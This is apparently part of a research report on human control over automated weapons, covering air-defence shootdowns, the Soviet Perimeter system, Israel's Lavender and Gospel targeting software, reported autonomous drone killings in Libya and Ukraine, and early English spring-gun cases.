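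In their view, this practice has created an unspoken norm. States rarely say that a minute is enough time to decide, or that an operator may approve an attack without understanding how the system classified the target. But if at least 89 militaries use automated air defences and few object, such arrangements start to look acceptable. Diplomats who later try to define "meaningful human control" may then adopt a standard that the use of existing weapons has already weakened.

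Bode and Watts propose that, for each decision to attack, operators should understand how the system selects targets and where it tends to fail, know enough about the surrounding situation, and be able to question the system's output. The crew that shot down the Tornado lacked much of the necessary information about the situation and had little time or training to question the output. The Vincennes case is weaker evidence for Bode and Watts's argument. The ship's crew had correct data and made the decision themselves, so the crew of a less automated ship might have made the same mistake.

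Supporters of these weapons reply that the systems work within strict limits. A ship's gun fires at fast objects approaching the ship, usually over open water, and the crew can turn it off. It also protects them from missiles that people can't reliably stop by hand. Despite his criticism, Hawley accepts that a large missile attack would overwhelm operators who tried to approve every shot, and that operators can trust a machine too little as well as too much.

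This reply is convincing for a Phalanx facing a missile at sea, but much less so for the Patriots of 2003, which operated without the limits that would have made automatic fire reasonable. Their target profile for anti-radiation missiles was very broad, and thousands of friendly aircraft were flying around them.

It is harder to show that the accepted standard has fallen over time. Hawley offers some support for this, writing that the American requirement of "positive human control" over air defences has never had a clear definition, and that officials may consider it met if there is "a warm body" at the controls. But the Air Force tightened control of the Patriot after the accidents, and Hawley reported that its restrictions were still in place in 2017. Bode and Watts acknowledge such changes, but argue that the changes haven't led states to question whether air defences should become still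 more automated.

### Near misses, secrecy and blame

Inquiries usually begin after someone has died, so they may miss the many occasions when a crew almost fired at a friendly aircraft or rightly overruled the software. Hawley heard of several close calls with the Patriot's automatic mode in the 1991 Gulf War, but they remained anecdotes. In South Africa, investigators learned that a pin had failed on a similar gun in another country and that nobody had reported it. A warning might have led technicians to check the gun at Lohatlha.

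Much of the evidence is also secret. The Defense Science Board published only a short summary of its findings on the Patriot, and the full report is classified. The published Vincennes report has many names and some passages blacked out. In *Release Lohatlha Report*, published on Politicsweb, a South African opposition party complained that the government had completed the report on the 2007 accident but was withholding it as too sensitive. Outsiders therefore can't check how investigators established the mechanical cause.

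Armed forces also investigate themselves and have an interest in the result. The Los Angeles Times article *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Crowe had first told the public that Flight 655 was diving and outside its air corridor. Fogarty's findings contradicted both statements. Although he was hardly a neutral judge, Crowe then reviewed the report. Perhaps with good reason, he concluded that the errors had probably not been decisive and argued that Iran bore the principal responsibility.

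Investigations don't always blame the operators. Fogarty found no negligent or culpable conduct by anyone in the US Navy, and a memorandum in the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) ordered the withdrawal of an administrative censure. By contrast, after the destroyer USS John McCain collided with an oil tanker in 2017, killing ten sailors, the Navy first blamed the crew. *Machine Failing* (2024) notes that later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software. It argues that flaws in how the military buys and develops software, years before crews use it, also contributed to the Vincennes and Patriot accidents.

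## Insider accounts of Perimeter and Lavender

Most public knowledge of Perimeter and Lavender comes from people who worked on or near them, and some of these people contradict one another. Perimeter is a Soviet system for ordering nuclear retaliation after an attack has killed the country's leaders. Lavender is an Israeli military database of suspected militants in Gaza. Outsiders can't check the accounts of either system against recorded data, the way investigators of the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns could check a crew's memories.

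### How Perimeter would order a launch

The journalist David Hoffman explained in an interview with Daily Kos (2009) that in the late 1970s Soviet leaders began to fear "decapitation", a nuclear strike that would kill them before they could order a response. They wanted the surviving missiles to receive a launch order even if nobody in Moscow was alive to give one.

In *Is the Dead Hand back?*, Podvig (2026), who studies Russia's nuclear forces, describes the procedure.

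1. The early-warning system detects a missile attack, and the leadership sends a "preliminary command". This doesn't launch anything, but it allows command posts to transmit a launch order later.
2. The command posts wait for that order.
3. If they lose contact with the leadership and have confirmation of an attack, such as nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, they may issue the order themselves.
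4. Command rockets, which carry radio transmitters instead of warheads, fly over the country and broadcast the order.
5. Surviving missiles in silos launch without any action by their crews.

Strictly speaking, Perimeter is the network of command rockets, one of several ways to send the launch order. "Dead Hand" is a looser name for the whole arrangement.

Military planners have already assigned Perimeter's targets, so the system doesn't choose them. The leaders have given permission that depends on certain conditions. The dispute is about the third step, whether an officer or an electronic circuit acts when those conditions hold.

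### Blair, Yarynich and the 1984 test

On 13 November 1984, years before the public knew Perimeter existed, American intelligence saw it at work and tracked two Soviet missiles fired 40 minutes apart. Bruce Blair, an American nuclear analyst, later learned what the missiles were from Russians who had designed and operated the system, and American officials confirmed important details. In *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, Blair (1993) explained that one was a command rocket from the Kapustin Yar test site. It relayed a launch order to the other, an ordinary long-range missile, which then flew to a test area in Kamchatka.

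The test is unusually good evidence because the Americans tracked both flights without relying on Russian witnesses. But it proves only that the equipment could pass on a launch order. No one could tell from the missiles' flight paths whether an officer or a circuit would make the final decision in a war.

Blair's account was ambiguous on this point. He wrote that the system could launch thousands of warheads automatically, but also that a small team had to be present to carry out "certain mechanical procedures". His source was Colonel Valery Yarynich, who later made clear that people in a protected command post held the final decision, according to Khodorkovsky (2026), in *Could a machine give Russia's nuclear launch order?*

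Yarynich knew Perimeter from working on it. In 1983 he spent ten days in a waterlogged tunnel in the Urals, proving that a radio signal could leave the mountain. The next year his superiors assigned him to fix Perimeter, which went on duty in 1985. After Yarynich's death, Hoffman wrote in West Hawaii Today (2012) that Yarynich had visited the system's round concrete bunkers, where a handful of duty officers might one day have had to decide whether to retaliate.

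Yarynich also had motives for talking. He had come to oppose keeping missiles ready for immediate launch, and he thought it "utter stupidity" to hide a system that could deter only an enemy who knew about it. Either view might have tempted him to exaggerate how automatic Perimeter was, but his correction made it sound less automatic, which is a reason to believe him.

Blair (2014) still described a "dead hand" that automated retaliation. He contrasted it with the American approach, in which presidents gave some generals and admirals conditional authority to launch. If Yarynich was right, the two approaches differed less than Blair suggested, because the officers in the bunker also had conditional authority, which took effect only after the leadership had sent the preliminary command.

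### The fully automatic version

Soviet engineers also designed a version in which sensors would detect nuclear explosions and launch the command rockets directly, without the officers. Much of the testimony about this version comes from interviews in Hines, Mishulovich and Shull's *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, a 1995 study for the Pentagon.

| Witness | Position | Account of the automatic trigger |
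|---|---|---|
| Oleg Belyakov, memo of 1985 | Head of the Communist Party's military industry department | The proposal was not getting enough attention |
| Varfolomei Korobushin, 1992 | Former deputy chief of staff of the rocket forces | It was in place, but off except in a crisis |
| Viktor Surikov, 1993 | Former deputy director of a missile institute | His team designed it, but it "was never realized" |
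| Andrian Danilevich, early 1990s | Former general staff officer | The military rejected the idea as too dangerous |

Korobushin told Hines that nobody would need to push a button. Surikov told Hines that two senior officials had approved the design before Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the general staff, rejected it on Korobushin's advice. Korobushin therefore seems to have helped stop a system he later described as working.

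Part of the conflict may come from the interviewers writing up both conversations from notes. In their write-up, Korobushin's tenses shift between a system that "would automatically launch" missiles and one that "would have been triggered". Burr and Savranskaya (2009), in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, add that the study's own analysts recognised the limits imposed by selective memory and the passage of time.

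Belyakov's memo is better evidence because he wrote it at the time, for colleagues rather than foreign researchers. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2006), Podvig's website, quotes his complaint that a proposal for a "fully automated retaliatory strike system" was being neglected. Under the proposal, leaders would switch the system on in a crisis and notify the enemy, which would have avoided the mistake in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, where the Soviets keep their doomsday machine secret. Belyakov would hardly have complained if such a system had already been in use. The memo doesn't rule out that the military adopted one later.

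Podvig's description has changed. In 2006 he wrote that the Soviet Union never built the automatic system and that Perimeter had no automatic response. In 2026 he wrote that the automatic capability existed in the 1980s but that the military did not use it. The later description fits most of the testimony better. Danilevich could have been remembering that commanders rejected automatic operation, and Korobushin could have been remembering equipment that was capable of it but switched off. Surikov's statement still doesn't fit, unless he meant only his own team's design.

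### Russian statements since 2025

Russian officials have revealed very little about Perimeter since 2025. In July that year Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, reminded President Trump on social media how dangerous the "Dead Hand" could be. He was taunting Trump in an online quarrel and gave no technical details.

Interest revived in September 2026 with Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026). The Danish outlet used procurement records to document a huge upgrade between 2018 and 2024 to the bunker in the mountain where Yarynich had tested his radio. The purchases included more than 600 kilometres of electric cable. Podvig disputes the word "reactivated", because the system had never stopped working. Alexander Kazakov, a Russian commentator quoted on a state media site in Belkin's *Ekspert Kazakov* (2026),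 agrees. Neither the cable purchases nor Kazakov's comment helps establish who makes the final decision.

Viktor Khalin, a retired major general who worked on the upgrade after 2005, wrote in a veterans' newspaper that Russia could now retaliate in both "automated" and "automatic" modes. Khodorkovsky, an exiled opponent of President Putin, explains that a person makes the final decision in the automated mode. In the automatic mode, the launch can go ahead without a human decision once the leadership has switched that mode on and the conditions are met. Khalin had inside knowledge but also an obvious reason to praise his own project, and he described what the equipment could do rather than which mode Russia uses.

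Khodorkovsky calls the difference between the modes enormous, but Podvig thinks it is fairly small. He argues that if an officer's job is to turn a key when a red light comes on, a wire from the light to the key would do much the same thing. He worries more about automation at an earlier stage, when people assess warning data and decide whether to send the preliminary command.

Podvig's argument depends on the officer obeying, but he mentions a time when the rocket forces' command centre sent a preliminary command by mistake. One missile division followed the procedure and raised its readiness, while the others recognised the error. A circuit would have carried out the command. However, an officer sealed in a bunker, with instruments indicating explosions and no reply from Moscow, would have much less information to help him spot a mistake.

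### How Lavender marked people

In April 2024 six Israeli intelligence officers described Lavender, a very different system, to Yuval Abraham, a journalist at the sister publications +972 Magazine and Local Call. All six served in the Gaza war that followed the Hamas attack on Israel in October 2023, and had first-hand experience of using AI to find targets. +972 also shared their accounts with the Guardian, as Fortune (2024) reported.

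*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024) reports that the software learned the characteristics of known militants and looked for them in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million people. It gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for the likelihood of belonging to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Changing phones often or being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant could raise a person's score. The number of people the software marked depended on where officers set the threshold, and at one stage it was as high as 37,000.

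About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a sample of several hundred names and judged about 90 per cent of them correct. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the raw intelligence behind each name. If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were not militants. The sources said Lavender sometimes marked police officers, civil defence workers, relatives of militants, or people who shared a militant's name.

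Those 3,700 people would be only about 1 in 600 people in Gaza, so Lavender had the same false-alarm problem as the school gun detectors. The estimate is also uncertain, because the sample could test only whether reviewers agreed with Lavender, and the reviewers may have defined "militant" too broadly.

One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to make sure that the target was male. The armed groups had no women in their ranks, so a woman on the list had to be a mistake. The check would not catch a male civil defence worker who was listed by mistake. At 20 seconds each, one person could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or just over five 40-hour weeks.

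### Strikes on family homes

Another program, "Where's Daddy?", alerted the army when a person on Lavender's list came home. Abraham's sources said the army often attacked people at home because they were easier to find there. They said the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant in the first weeks of the war, and more than 100 in strikes on some senior commanders.

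The sources also said that the army preferred unguided bombs for junior militants because guided ones were expensive and scarce. Hours could pass between the alert and the bombing, so some strikes killed a family after the target had left. An error in Lavender's list could therefore kill the wrong man and everyone who lived with him.

People made several of the decisions that led to these deaths. They set Lavender's threshold, allowed a quick check, chose to strike homes and set the limit on civilian deaths. The software let them apply those decisions to thousands of people.

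### Gospel and buildings

Habsora, or "the Gospel", marks buildings and other facilities that militants may be using, whereas Lavender marks people. The Conversation notes that an earlier +972 report described Habsora as generating targets "almost automatically". A former intelligence officer called it "a mass assassination factory".

An analyst may be able to check a building proposed by Gospel against aerial photographs, but nobody can see from a photograph whether a man belongs to Hamas. Even if militants use the building, civilians may live there too, and bombing it could kill them.

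The Israeli military has been much more open about Gospel. In November 2023 it said that the system recommends targets to analysts, who make their own identification. Earlier that year, Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that a machine had produced 100 targets in a day during the 2021 war in Gaza, compared with about 50 per year previously.

### The Israeli military's denial

The Israeli military rejected important parts of the account of Lavender. In a statement that the Guardian published in April 2024, it said it does not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is a terrorist. It described the "system" in question as a database for cross-referencing intelligence on members of armed groups, and said it is not a list of people approved for attack.

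According to the statement, analysts must independently verify that each target meets the requirements of international law and the military's own directives. The military also said that it assesses each strike individually and does not attack when it expects excessive civilian harm. It denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

The two accounts agree that the military had a database and that analysts used it. The military described its rules for checks, while the officers described what they did, so both accounts could be true if staff ignored the rules or commanders relaxed them. But the officers' account of the scores directly contradicts the military's denial that it used a system to predict who was a militant, since a score for how likely someone is to be a militant is a prediction.

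Some Israeli statements from before the report make the officers' version of the scoring more plausible. Progressive Hub cites a 2021 book by a "Brigadier General Y.S.", whom Abraham identified as the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's main electronic intelligence unit. Y.S. wanted a machine to remove the "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets. The Guardian reported on a 2023 lecture in which an officer from the unit described using data on known militants to find unknown ones, and stressed that people still made the decisions. Neither source shows how carefully anyone checked the names during the war.

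Later reporting supports the figures on civilian deaths. In December 2024 the New York Times described an order from 7 October 2023 that let mid-ranking officers approve strikes endangering up to 20 civilians. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed after the Hamas attack, but said its forces had continued to follow the law.

The Associated Press reported in February 2025 that an intelligence officer had found a list of students taking exams among the evidence against several people. The officer caught the error by reading the file. Careful human review could catch such mistakes, but Abraham's sources said the army did not require it for Lavender's names.

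### An official American account

The United States has described its own use of targeting software more openly. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg in February 2024 that computer vision had helped find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria that month. She said a person checked every step involving AI. In Central Command's tests, software that also recommended weapons and an order of attack often did worse than people.

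Moore describes software that looks for objects such as rocket launchers. A trained analyst can check the software's label against the image, perhaps in a few seconds, but a check that short is much less useful for a prediction about a person's loyalties. Moore, like the Israeli military, also had an interest in saying that humans were in control, and outsiders can't see how long each check took.

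### Who waits for whom

The table follows Yarynich on Perimeter and Abraham's sources on Lavender.

| Step | Perimeter | Lavender |
|---|---|---|
| Detect and classify | Early-warning staff and sensors identify an attack | Software scores people |
| Select | Planners assign targets in advance | Software, above a threshold that officers set |
| Authorise | Leaders conditionally, then duty officers | Officers, sometimes after about 20 seconds |
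| Fire | Missiles launch on a radio signal | Air crews drop bombs |

Both systems put a human in the loop. Perimeter's equipment stops at the third step until the duty officers act, so nothing launches if they refuse. Officers using Lavender could also refuse, but the software kept supplying names and their commanders wanted targets quickly.

Officers also face different difficulties in the two systems. A duty officer in the Perimeter bunker would face one decision, perhaps with hardly any reliable information, and if cut off from the outside world might learn nothing by waiting. An officer using Lavender could in principle open the intelligence file but had dozens of names to approve in a day, so more time might have saved people on the list.

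### Anonymity, memory and missing documents

The Perimeter witnesses gave their names, so researchers could compare their accounts with their careers and with one another. But most were recalling decisions from years earlier. They had also spent their working lives in a system that kept such matters secret even from colleagues, so someone who knew the engineering might not have known the standing orders.

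The Lavender sources spoke within about six months of the events, so memory is less of a problem, but anonymity is a bigger one. +972 Magazine (2024) identifies the six only by an initial, so readers can't tell whether they worked in different units or all saw the same few weeks in the same office. Their agreement is more reassuring about things each saw directly, such as how long a check took, than about figures like 37,000, which they may all have heard from the same superior.

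An officer troubled by the deaths might exaggerate the software's influence to make his own part seem smaller. But an officer who says he approved a bombing after 20 seconds is also admitting to something others may blame him for. The journalists had a point of view too, since +972 has long criticized Israel's treatment of Palestinians, though they published the military's denial.

Neither set of accounts comes with the records that would settle the main question. For Perimeter, these would be the duty officers' orders and the equipment settings, which Russia has good reason to keep secret. For Lavender, a log of when each officer opened and approved each name would show whether 20 seconds was normal or one man's habit. If the software kept such a log, the Israeli military could check this without identifying any of the six sources.

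## Field reports of drones that chose their own targets

Journalists have described each of three attacks as possibly the first time an autonomous drone killed someone. They took place in Libya in 2020, near the Ukrainian city of Bakhmut in about 2024, and in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. With Lavender, an officer approved each name, but in these attacks reportedly nobody approved the particular target. The evidence for that is much better in some cases than in others.

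| | Libya | Bakhmut | Zaporizhzhia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who made the claim | UN investigators | The maker of the drones | Ukrainian officials and experts |
| Physical evidence | Signs that the drone was in Libya | Bodies and a truck that piloted drones found later | Wreckage, a small computer and its code |
| Deaths | Not stated | Apparently two soldiers | Three civilians |
| Did the machine choose what it hit? | Unknown | Yes, if the maker is right | Probably not, because it seems to have missed its target |

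### One paragraph about Libya

The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) investigated breaches of an arms embargo. One paragraph of its 548-page report mentions the Kargu-2, a small Turkish drone with four rotors that carries an explosive charge and dives at its target. In spring 2020, forces loyal to the government in Tripoli, with Turkish help, were driving back the troops of Khalifa Haftar, a commander from the east.

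The panel wrote that armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" Haftar's supply convoys and retreating troops. It gave the Kargu-2 as an example of such a system, and listed other loitering munitions alongside it. It said the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator, and called this a "fire, forget and find" capability.

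The passage omits almost everything needed to establish whether a person or a drone chose the targets. The word "or" leaves open the possibility that a piloted aircraft carried out any particular attack. "Remotely engaged" would normally suggest a distant operator. The sentence about programming describes what the drones could do without a radio link, but doesn't establish whether they had one at the time. The panel gave no place, date or number of deaths for any Kargu-2 attack.

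Zachary Kallenborn, an American researcher on drone weapons, argued that the panel strongly implied deaths. According to Live Science's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya*, he relied partly on the phrase "significant casualties" in the next paragraph of the panel's report. But the sentence before that phrase ends by mentioning Haftar's Pantsir air-defence systems, and the phrase most naturally refers to them. The Pantsirs' crews may well have died, but the panel credited armed drones and autonomous weapons together with defeating the systems.

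The usual date for the attacks, March 2020, is also doubtful. The Libyan prime minister announced the offensive on 27 March, and the panel wrote that the attacks on retreating troops came after that. Its list of arms transfers gives 27 May as the date the Kargu-2 was identified. The drone could have arrived earlier without the panel noticing, but the panel's paragraph on the attacks does not say it was used in March.

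### How the press and the manufacturer responded

Many articles had inaccurate headlines but included the correct caveat in the text. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) opened by stating as fact that a drone able to select its own targets had attacked soldiers, then noted that it was unclear whether anyone had died. Connecticut Public (2021) wrote that such a weapon had "made its wartime debut" but added that the UN experts had not explicitly reported a killing. The Daily Star's *New era of robot war may be underway unnoticed* attributed the phrase "autonomous mode" to the UN report, but the phrase does not appear in the panel's account of the fighting.

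STM, the Turkish state-owned company that makes the Kargu-2, denied that its drone had attacked autonomously. Its chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, stressed the role of "a manual operator pressing a button", according to the EurAsian Times. TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* quotes İsmail Demir, a Turkish defence official, as saying that Turkey could "technologically" field the capability to attack autonomously, but that its forces never attacked a target they had not fully identified.

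STM's advertising makes the denial harder to accept. In 2021 the company was promoting the drone's machine-learning software as effective against vehicles and people. STM (2025) later released a video in which six Kargus split up automatically, and three with anti-personnel warheads dived towards a mock group of soldiers. But advertising can exaggerate autonomy. STM calls another version of the Kargu "fully autonomous" while describing a test in which it attacked "under operator control".

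Kallenborn acknowledged in George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren't science fiction* (2021) that outsiders knew the drone could attack people autonomously, but not whether it had. Jack McDonald, a war studies lecturer at King's College London, pointed out that howitzers and long-range missiles were also in use, which makes it hard to attribute deaths to any one weapon (quoted in a Verge article excerpted in Rešlová's teaching case *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*). Kargu-2s probably flew in Libya, and some may have searched for targets by themselves, but the public evidence doesn't support calling this the first autonomous killing.

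Hitoshi Nasu, a professor of international law, thinks the argument about a first death is misguided. In the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), he asks instead whether the drone could recognise a soldier who was wounded or trying to surrender. This question is especially important because the panel described attacks on retreating troops.

### The test near Bakhmut

The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) records a much more direct claim, which New Scientist published on 10 June 2026. At a Ukrainian embassy press event, Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy, the owner of a Ukrainian drone company, described a single test in which ten quadcopters flew to the front line in what he called "Terminator Mode", set to attack whatever they found in a chosen area.

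Nobody could watch or stop the drones. AVbrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying there was no connection to them and no video. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* reports that piloted drones later flew over the area and found "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

If this account is accurate, it clearly describes an autonomous use of force, and the quadcopters worked like the unlinked search drone. But it is only an inference that the drones killed the soldiers. Witnesses saw the drones leave and later saw bodies, but nobody saw a drone hit a soldier, and artillery and piloted drones were also killing people along the same front. A picture of the ground showing no bodies shortly before the flight, or quadcopter fragments beside the bodies, would make the inference much stronger.

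The numbers also fit poorly with Kokhanovskyy's confidence that "everything will be dead" in the area. Ten drones left, and the later flight found two dead soldiers and a truck. Even if each of these took a separate drone, the other seven hit something else, hit one of the same targets again, or hit nothing. Without video, he could not know how many targets they missed.

Kokhanovskyy has a commercial interest in the story and wants Ukraine to relax its rules, which forbid full autonomy in the final stage of an attack. The Small Wars Journal reports that he is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that needs a person only for the last step. But he takes some risk by admitting to a test that those rules would now forbid, and he said his company had not repeated it.

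He was also vague about the date, saying in June 2026 that the test happened "two years ago", which journalists reported as 2024. With an exact day and place, researchers could look for satellite pictures or Russian reports of losses.

Later accounts of the test were more certain but added no new evidence. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Autonomous AI Drones Cause Fatalities in Ukraine Combat Test* (2026) calls it the "first confirmed instance" of AI systems causing deaths in combat. The Small Wars Journal is more careful and begins its assessment with "if true".

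People still decided where to send the drones. If the software attacked everything it found, that decision was the only thing that protected anybody. A medic or a lost Ukrainian scout in the area would have been as likely a target as a Russian rifleman.

### The drone that hit a wall in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya, a cheap drone that looks like a model aeroplane, exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. The New York Times reported on 24 August that artificial intelligence had guided the drone without an operator. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the newspaper's evidence, which came from Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators.

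They believe the drones work like this:

1. Before launch, an operator programs the drone to fly to a particular place, in this case the petrol station.
2. The drone uses stored pictures of the terrain to stay on course.
3. Near the station, software searches the camera image for kinds of objects it has learned to recognise, such as propane tanks.
4. The drone picks one and dives at it.

The drone did not reach the tanks. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), it failed to get round a building and exploded nearby. Yildirim (2026) writes in *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* that it crashed into a wall.

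Investigators had several reasons to think that nobody was flying the drone. It was in a group of about six, which had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and none of them was transmitting radio signals. It carried a Jetson Orin, a small computer from the American chipmaker Nvidia that costs a few hundred dollars. The computer's data was not encrypted, so the investigators could see the terrain pictures and the code for recognising targets.

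Nvidia confirmed from reporters' photographs that the computers in two other drones were Jetson Orins. But the Times did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians, and the description of its code comes from Ukrainian experts, whose country is at war with Russia. Russia has not publicly acknowledged the attack.

Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the Nvidia chip "the best proof" that Russia is testing autonomous targeting (Staples, 2026, *The AI drone that killed on its own*). The code seems like better proof, because the chip, a Jetson Orin, can also steer a drone by comparing pictures of the ground, without choosing a target. Finding the chip shows only that the drone had the computing power to choose one.

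### Whether the machine chose anything

Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) writes in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, published shortly before the November talks in Geneva, that the Russian operators "selected a target category, not a victim". This fairly describes the operators' role, but the drone did not select a victim either; at most it selected a propane tank, which it failed to reach.

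The drone may not have got as far as choosing a target. If it hit the wall before its software recognised a tank, the deaths resulted from a navigation failure, and an older missile flying to fixed coordinates could have killed the same people in the same way. If the software had already picked a tank and was steering towards it, the deaths resulted from an attack on a target that no person had individually chosen. A record of what the software detected, and when, could show which happened, but the terrain pictures and the code can't.

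How much choice the operators left to the machine is also debatable. They picked the petrol station, and a station may have only one group of tanks, so arguably they selected the target and the software only decided where on it to strike. But if the software would have dived at any similar tank it passed on the way, the operators had chosen much less. The answer depends on where the software began searching, which investigators might be able to determine from the program.

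The strike is good evidence that Russia has sent drones into a city with no way for a person to call them off, but these doubts make it weaker evidence that a machine's choice of target killed anyone. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, says only that experts "believe" these are the first such deaths that Russia has inflicted.

### What wreckage can show

| Find | What it supports | What it leaves open |
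|---|---|---|
| No antenna | Nobody could steer the drone or cancel the attack by radio | Whether it searched for a target or flew to a fixed point |
| A small general-purpose computer | The drone could process images on board | What the computer was doing |
| Stored terrain pictures | The drone could navigate by sight, and over which ground | What it was meant to hit there |
| Recognition code | Which kinds of objects it could treat as targets | Whether the code was running, and whether it had found a match |
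| A log of detections | What the software picked, and when | What the commander knew and intended |

As with the Altius, the wreckage of a Kargu-2 would not show whether a person or the drone chose the target, because one used autonomously "will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually", as Kallenborn told The Verge. A missing part can reveal more, since a Molniya without an antenna cannot have had a pilot controlling it by radio. However, investigators also need to check for a fibre-optic cable, which some drones in Ukraine trail behind them to carry commands.

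The wreckage cannot show what the Russians who programmed the drone intended. They may have thought the petrol station supplied the Ukrainian army, or they may have wanted a large fire in a city. They may or may not have considered that people would be sheltering nearby. Only orders, messages or witnesses could establish this, and these are all on the Russian side.

### Why jamming encourages autonomy

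A piloted drone sends video to its operator by radio and receives commands the same way. An enemy can jam both with a stronger signal. The picture then freezes, the operator can no longer steer, and the drone usually misses.

Armies first dealt with jamming by letting software take over once the operator has marked a target, as in the tracking drone. Meduza reports that until now this was the only way either side in Ukraine had used machine vision on a large scale. But it works only if the link lasts until the operator has marked the target. If jamming cuts the link earlier, armies have to give up the attack or let the software select the target too.

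Jamming can create a strong incentive to use software that chooses its own targets, because it lowers the standard the software has to meet. Suppose jamming stops eight out of ten piloted drones, and the other two hit their targets. Software that works without a link finds the right target only half the time, so five out of ten drones succeed. The other five might hit nothing, or something else, such as a bus. A commander who counts only destroyed targets would still prefer the software, even though a pilot with a working link would make far fewer mistakes.

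Operators also have a reason to transmit nothing after launch, since radio silence makes them harder to find and kill. In an STM field test, a Kargu drone with a radio sensor located the pilot of a hostile drone from the pilot's signals.

This explanation is plausible, but the three attacks offer little direct evidence for it. In Libya, the jamming that the UN panel described came from a Turkish system on the same side as the Kargu-2s, and it disabled Haftar's drones. Kokhanovskyy's quadcopters had no connection to jam. The drones in Zaporizhzhia had no antennas, so no one lost contact with them in flight. If jamming was a cause there, it was because the designers expected it and built the drones without a link.

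Fibre-optic cables resist jamming and keep a human in control, but they limit a drone's range and can snag. Autonomy would appeal to an army even without jamming, because it lets a few people launch many drones at once. Ukrainian officials say Russia has been testing these drones in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026. Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, says Ukraine is running its own tests in Crimea, with no reported deaths so far.

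### Harpy and the meaning of "first"

It is hard to call any of these attacks the first, because Israel Aerospace Industries developed the Harpy, a drone that homes in on enemy radars, in the 1980s. The company calls the Harpy an autonomous weapon. The drone can circle for up to nine hours, waiting for a radar to switch on.

If a Harpy ever killed a radar's crew, a machine had selected the target in the same sense as in the later claims. Landmines were killing people without a human choosing the victim long before that. The UN panel listed a Harpy among the weapons that reached the Tripoli government's side and dated its identification seven weeks before that of the Kargu-2, but the headlines were about the Kargu-2.

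The Harpy and the Kargu-2 differ mainly in their target profiles, since neither needs a human to choose the particular target. The Harpy's target profile is a radar signal, and Kallenborn pointed out that a child walking down the street doesn't carry a powerful radar. The Kargu-2 uses a camera and can treat a person as the target, so a software error could make it attack that child.

A target profile made of objects or signals can still endanger people. The Kargu with a radio sensor homes on transmissions, much as the Harpy does, but many people carry radios. The Molniya's software had reportedly learned to recognise propane tanks, which are easy to identify and often stand where civilians work and buy fuel. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that it could also check for people nearby, so it might harm them even if it recognised every tank correctly.

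## What courts, treaties and military rules require of humans

Courts first dealt with machines that shoot people about two hundred years ago, when English landowners guarded their woods and gardens with spring guns. The owner was usually absent when the gun went off, so judges had to decide whether people may use a device to do what they could not lawfully do in person. The same question has since come up with mines, police robots and drones.

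### Spring guns in England and America

In Ilott v Wilkes (1820), a man went into a wood to gather nuts, although he knew there were spring guns in it. He trod on a hidden wire and a gun shot him. The Court of King's Bench would not let him sue. The judges held that he had accepted the risk by going in, even though he didn't know where the guns were.

This reasoning is weak because a warning doesn't normally make violence lawful. If the landowner had put up a sign threatening to shoot nut-gatherers and had then shot one himself, the sign would have been no defence.

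Bird v Holbrook (1828) had the opposite result. Holbrook grew valuable tulips in a walled garden about a mile from his house. After thieves took some, he set a spring gun and put up no notice, because he wanted to catch the thief. A young man named Bird climbed the wall in daylight to fetch a neighbour's escaped peahen, and the gun shot him in the leg. The Court of Common Pleas ruled for Bird, mainly because Holbrook had given no warning. Justice Burrough gave a broader reason. He said Holbrook could not even have arrested Bird if he had been there, and "no man can do indirectly that which he is forbidden to do directly".

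Parliament had already made it a crime, in an Act of 1827, to set a spring gun or man trap intending to kill or seriously injure a trespasser, with or without a notice. The Act exempted devices set inside a dwelling house between sunset and sunrise, when a householder might have had to fight off a burglar. Both the ban and the exception remain in English law.

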